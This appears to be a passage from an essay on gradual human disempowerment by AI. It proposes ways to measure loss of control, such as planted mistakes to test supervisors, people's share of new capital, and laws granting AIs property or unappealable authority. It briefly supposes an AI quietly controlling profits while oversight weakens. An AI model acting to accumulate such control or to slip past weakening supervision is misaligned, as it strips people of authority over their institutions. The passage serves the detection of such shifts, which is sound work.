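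The subject has reached general politics. In a TIME opinion article, *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, Marshall (2026) warned that key decisions across global society could soon be "transferred from humans to machines". Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate in 2028, told Axios that God gave humanity dominion over the Earth, "not to robots, not to agents". If candidates campaign on this, voters could change the law at the next election, which may be soon enough for titles and taxes. They would find it harder to restore skills that their institutions had already lost.

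### Signs that people are losing control

How often people overturn AI decisions can be a misleading measure of their real authority, because the rate can fall either when the AI improves or when supervision weakens. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions a month, of which 50 are wrong, and its supervisors overturn 40 of those. A better model later makes only 10 mistakes, and they overturn one. The rate of overturned decisions has fallen from 4% to 0.1%, partly because the AI has improved, but also because the supervisors now catch 10% of its mistakes instead of 80%. Nine mistakes get through instead of ten, so the results are slightly better even though the supervisors catch few of the mistakes.

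To measure this, a company has to know how many mistakes there were. It could plant some, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into X-ray scans to test their staff. It could also switch an AI off for a week and see which work stopped. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests tracking such data over long periods to detect disempowerment before its worst effects. It also repeats a call by Kulveit and colleagues to look for thresholds beyond which human influence is in serious danger. If people caught a steadily smaller share of the planted mistakes, that would be a good early warning.

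Following an AI's advice is not a bad sign in itself. A patient who always follows a good doctor's advice hasn't lost control of her life. *Who's in Charge?* distinguishes deference from disempowerment, which depends on whether people end up with, for example, distorted beliefs about reality or value judgements that aren't really their own. Researchers would therefore also need to ask people what they were trying to achieve and check whether they achieved it.

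For economic share, the most informative figure is the share of new capital that people own, because their share of the total changes slowly. Suppose people own 99% of all capital but only 70% of what the economy adds. They still own 84.5% after the capital stock doubles once, and about 77% after it doubles again. Ownership of the newest chips, data centres and power stations would show the lower share from the beginning. Statisticians would have to trace each asset through any chain of companies to a living person. They should also record how much money owners withdraw, since an AI could control profits that it never paid out.

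Formal title is the easiest to track. The clearest signs of its loss would be laws that let AIs own property, let companies exist without a human owner, or let an AI make rulings that can't be appealed to a person. Such laws would probably come late, after people had lost much of their real authority, so it would also help to record when someone last used each power against an AI's advice and succeeded. The British monarch can still legally refuse to approve a bill, but none has done so since 1708.
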